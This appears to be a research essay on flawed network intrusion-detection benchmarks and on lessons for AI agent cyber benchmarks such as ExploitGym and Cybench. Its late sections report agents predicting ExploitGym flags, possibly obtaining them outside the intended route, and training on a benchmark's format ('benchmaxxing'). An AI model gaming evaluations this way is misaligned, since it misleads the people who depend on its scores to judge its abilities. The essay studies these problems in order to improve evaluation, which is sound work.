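At first, researchers had few alternatives to the DARPA data. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) gives this as the reason the data was still in use ten years later. Real traffic is hard to share because it contains passwords and private messages. An organisation can remove the packet contents before releasing it, but then nobody can use the data to test a detector that inspects them.

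Labelling network traffic also takes more work than labelling everyday images, because even experts can struggle to tell whether a connection is malicious. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann's *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* describes LARIAT, a testbed that Lincoln Laboratory developed to make new evaluations easier. But a testbed takes more effort to use than a table of labelled records.

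Brown and colleagues noted that finding the faults had taken experts a great deal of manual work, so they tried NetADHICT, an automatic tool that groups packets by short patterns of bytes. The groups stayed much the same over time on traffic from their own laboratory, but on the DARPA data, bursts of activity created groups that soon emptied, a fault that earlier analyses had missed.

Their packet counts also show how quickly the data aged. About 27% of the packets in one week of DARPA traffic were Telnet, an unencrypted remote login service, and none were HTTPS, which is encrypted web traffic. Their laboratory's traffic had no Telnet and about 2% HTTPS. A data-mining researcher with only the KDD table couldn't have run NetADHICT, because the table contains no packets.

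A scarcity of alternatives explains less of the recent use of flawed datasets. Goldschmidt and Chudá list 89 public datasets, 51 of them collected since 2020, and argue that many researchers don't know about them. Researchers also use familiar datasets because they make comparison easy. Hemachandran and Anand chose the two KDD datasets so that they could compare their results directly with the many already published. *An efficient intrusion detection system for IoT security using CNN decision forest* similarly justifies its use of NSL-KDD by the dataset's wide adoption in the field.

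Continuing to use the KDD data is a sensible choice for each researcher. A reviewer can see at once whether a new method beats the published scores, whereas a new dataset may require the researcher to rerun everyone else's methods. But each paper adds another KDD score to compare with, which makes the data harder for the next researcher to abandon.

Divekar, Parekh and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection*, thought that researchers were reluctant to "start from scratch" on another dataset, so they tried to make switching easier by publishing the results of standard methods on a newer one, UNSW-NB15. This was a good idea, but UNSW-NB15 turned out to have a time-to-live shortcut of its own. Many researchers who moved to CIC-IDS2017 had a similar problem. That dataset appeared in 29% of the 45 papers Goldschmidt and Chudá surveyed, and most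 of those papers used the original version, which has known errors.

Heavy reuse can also narrow what researchers work on. Parlanti and Catania found that NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017 all emphasise the late stages of an attack, when the damage is already under way. Recognising early warning signs does little to raise a detector's score on these datasets.

### The case for keeping a flawed benchmark

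Defenders of the old data argue that a flawed test can still show which of two methods is better. *Phases vs. Levels using Decision Trees for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2012) says NSL-KDD may not represent real networks but is good enough to "help researchers compare different intrusion detection methods". Some evidence supports this view. When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the DARPA data, the five detectors they tested caught far fewer attacks but ranked in the same order.

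Some flaws matter less for some detectors. Snort looks for the content of known attacks, so unrealistic background traffic has little effect on whether it recognises one. Brugger and Chow concluded that researchers could still use the DARPA data to test which attacks a detector caught, but that the false alarm figures from those tests were meaningless.

Giving up shared data also makes results harder to check. Most of the papers in Goldschmidt and Chudá's survey used data that the researchers had collected themselves, and most of those researchers didn't release it, so other people can't repeat their tests or look for artifacts in the data. A public dataset with known faults at least lets other people measure how much the faults affect results.

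A flawed benchmark can rank methods in the wrong order if they rely on the flaw to different degrees. Suppose detector A catches 60% of attacks by detecting real signs of intrusion and another 5% only because of an artifact in the data, while for detector B the figures are 50% and 25%. B scores higher on the flawed data, 75% to 65%, but A would catch more attacks on a real network without the artifact.

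Hemachandran and Anand reported that their own system's advantage depended on the dataset. It outperformed four other methods on the KDD data but only tied for the best F1 score on UNSW-NB15. There it also lost its advantage in coping with changes in traffic, which it was designed to handle. The two datasets differ in many ways, so an artifact may not be the cause, but someone who had seen only the KDD results would have expected the system to clearly outperform the others.

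Rankings are also unreliable when scores depend more on how each researcher ran the test than on which method was tested. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found that careful studies disagree about which detection algorithm is best. One ranks random forest first, with 99.9% accuracy against 98% for two kinds of neural network, while two others each rank a different kind of neural network first. Le argues that differences in the tests explain the disagreement better than differences between the algorithms.

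Researchers who use the same dataset may still run different tests. *Phases vs. Levels* trained on 10,156 NSL-KDD records and tested on another 93,271. The official test set has only 22,544 records, so the paper's results aren't comparable with results from that set.

*Adaptive TreeHive*, which calls NSL-KDD the most popular benchmark for intrusion detection, describes using the benchmark's official test set for validation (checking a model during development) and its harder test set for the final result. The harder set is the official one without its easiest records, so every record in the final test was also in the validation data. Any tuning on that data could have raised the final score.

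### Two surveys of published research

Faults in evaluation are common even at the best security conferences. Arp and colleagues selected 30 papers from ten years of the four leading ones. Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper and judged whether each of ten pitfalls was present, partly present, absent or impossible to determine from the text. They discussed their verdicts with a third reviewer, who could settle disputes, and gave the paper's authors the benefit of the doubt. The reviewers revised their criteria twice and reassessed the finished papers each time.

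Before those discussions, the reviewers' agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and values above 0.8 count as reliable. Besides the sampling bias in 90% of papers, they found data snooping at least partly present in 73%. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers themselves discussed only 22% of the instances.

Arp and colleagues also wrote to 135 of the papers' authors. All 49 who replied agreed that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and 92% agreed that lab-only evaluation was common in the field. The replies covered only 13 of the 30 papers, and authors who accepted the criticism may have been more likely to answer.

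Evertz and colleagues did a similar survey of research on language models and security. Two of the fifteen researchers involved reviewed each paper independently and then compared their verdicts. A larger group decided the cases on which they couldn't agree. Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them.

It's tempting to compare the two sets of figures, but the surveys counted different things:

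| | Machine learning in security | Language models and security |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 30, chosen as representative examples | All 72 that met the selection criteria |
| Source | Four security conferences over ten years | Eight security and software engineering conferences, 2023–2024 |
| Pitfalls | Ten, covering machine learning in general | Nine, chosen for their relevance to language models |
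| Suspected but unproven pitfalls | Not counted | Counted as "likely present" |
| Fewest pitfalls in any paper | Three | One |
| Share of pitfalls discussed | 22% | 15.7% |

Including suspected pitfalls changes the results substantially. Evertz and colleagues found at least likely data leakage in 47 of the 72 papers (65%), and ten of those 47 (21%) discussed it. Without the 27 papers marked only as likely, the count falls to 20 (28%), of which nine (45%) discussed it. The surveys therefore can't show whether research practice has improved or got worse.

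The most common pitfall in the second survey was failing to identify the model precisely enough for someone else to repeat the test. It was fully present in 53 of the 72 papers, and none of them discussed it. Evertz and colleagues ran a published method for detecting hate speech on different versions of GPT-4. One version caught 82% of the hateful posts and another caught 41%, so a benchmark score reported only for "GPT-4" could refer to either.

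### Whether agent benchmarks create the same incentives

Privacy is less of an obstacle to testing agents' attack skills, because open-source code and its past flaws are already public. It still limits tests of defence, which need records from real organisations. The BOTS v1 defence test, for example, covers just two incidents.

AI developers also have more control over their own scores than the DARPA contestants had, because Lincoln Laboratory scored the contestants' alarms. A company that tests its own model can choose the benchmark, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the budget, and then decide whether to publish the result. It can make the model look better through these choices without falsifying anything.

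AI companies abandon benchmarks much faster than intrusion detection researchers did. Anthropic's latest system card omitted Cybench about two years after the benchmark's release, while some researchers still use the KDD data. A company gains little by advertising a new model with a score its old model matched, but a research paper can report a tiny improvement. For example, Hemachandran and Anand say one component of their system has a measurable benefit because it raised the F1 score by 0.042 percentage points.

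However, people who would drop a benchmark because its scores are too high may keep using it despite evidence that the scores are wrong. OpenAI's score on the faulty first version of CVE-Bench is an example. Like the KDD data, an old version is attractive because earlier scores are available for comparison.

Replacing benchmarks quickly also gives outsiders less time to find faults in each one. McHugh's critique came two years after the first DARPA evaluation, and Mahoney and Chan's came four years after the second. At that pace, a critique of an agent benchmark could arrive after developers had moved on to another flawed one.

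Relying on a few benchmarks encourages what Abdelnabi and colleagues call "benchmaxxing", or training a model on a benchmark's format and environment. They suspect that a model could gain from learning how capture-the-flag tasks are usually structured, even if it had never seen the test tasks. They don't test this, but if they are right, new tasks in the same format would not completely solve the problem.

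When a benchmark is private, outsiders depend on its operator to report mistakes, as AISI did with its Zero Energy range. A company that sells access to a private benchmark, or whose product does well on it, would have less incentive to report mistakes. Independent evaluators can find them if companies give them enough access, as METR did with OpenAI's version of ExploitGym.

### Choosing between repair and retirement

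The right response depends on the fault and on what people want the score to show:

| Problem | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Particular tasks, labels or grading rules are wrong | Repair them and issue a new version | Mislabelled flows in CICIDS2017 |
| The benchmark leaves out an important ability | Add a second test and report its score separately | CyberGym's main task, which describes the flaw to the agent |
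| A fault affects most of the data | Stop using the data for any claim the fault affects | False alarm rates on the DARPA traffic |
| The best systems all score about the same | Stop using the benchmark to compare them | Cybench |
| The answers are widely available | Replace the tasks | Old capture-the-flag tasks with public write-ups |

A repair requires the original materials, such as the raw traffic behind CICIDS2017. The developers should run several older systems on the repaired version. If the scores barely change, earlier results are still useful, but if the ranking changes, people should stop citing those results. The developers should also put a warning on the old version, since many people will otherwise keep downloading it.

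A partial repair can keep bad data in use. NSL-KDD kept the simulated traffic, and researchers were still using it 17 years later. Before repairing a benchmark, developers should ask whether even a perfect repair would let it support the claims people base on it.

Updating a benchmark on a fixed schedule makes this decision easier. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare the idea to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's spending changes. Agreeing on the schedule in advance also avoids having to persuade the people with the highest scores to give them up.

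### What to do with ExploitGym

ExploitGym has serious faults, but they are specific enough to repair. Agents could predict its flags, at least one developer ran it without the judge, and many of its tasks may be impossible to solve as intended. A repaired version could use unpredictable flags, require the judge for any published score, and leave out tasks that an expert can't solve by the intended route.

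Removing the impossible tasks could change the scores considerably. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% in November, which would be about 436 of the 898 tasks. If 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, as the developers estimate, and the model got no credit for any of them, it solved between 69% and 81% of the rest. If only the 198 tasks that no model had solved are impossible, it solved 62% of the rest. ExploitGym may therefore have much less room to measure progress than the published score suggests. However, the score could fall again if the judge rejects flags that the model obtained in some other way.

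Scores from before and after the repair won't be comparable until the developers have rerun some of the same models. Agents in the repaired ExploitGym would still receive the flaw to attack, so testing whether they can find flaws by themselves requires a second benchmark, such as CyberGym without its vulnerability descriptions.

The developers could also decide now when to retire the repaired version. If it has 629 tasks and the leading models solve about 90% of them, a difference of less than about three percentage points between two of those models could easily be due to chance. The benchmark could then no longer reliably rank the leading models, but it could still show when a cheaper or openly available model had caught up.
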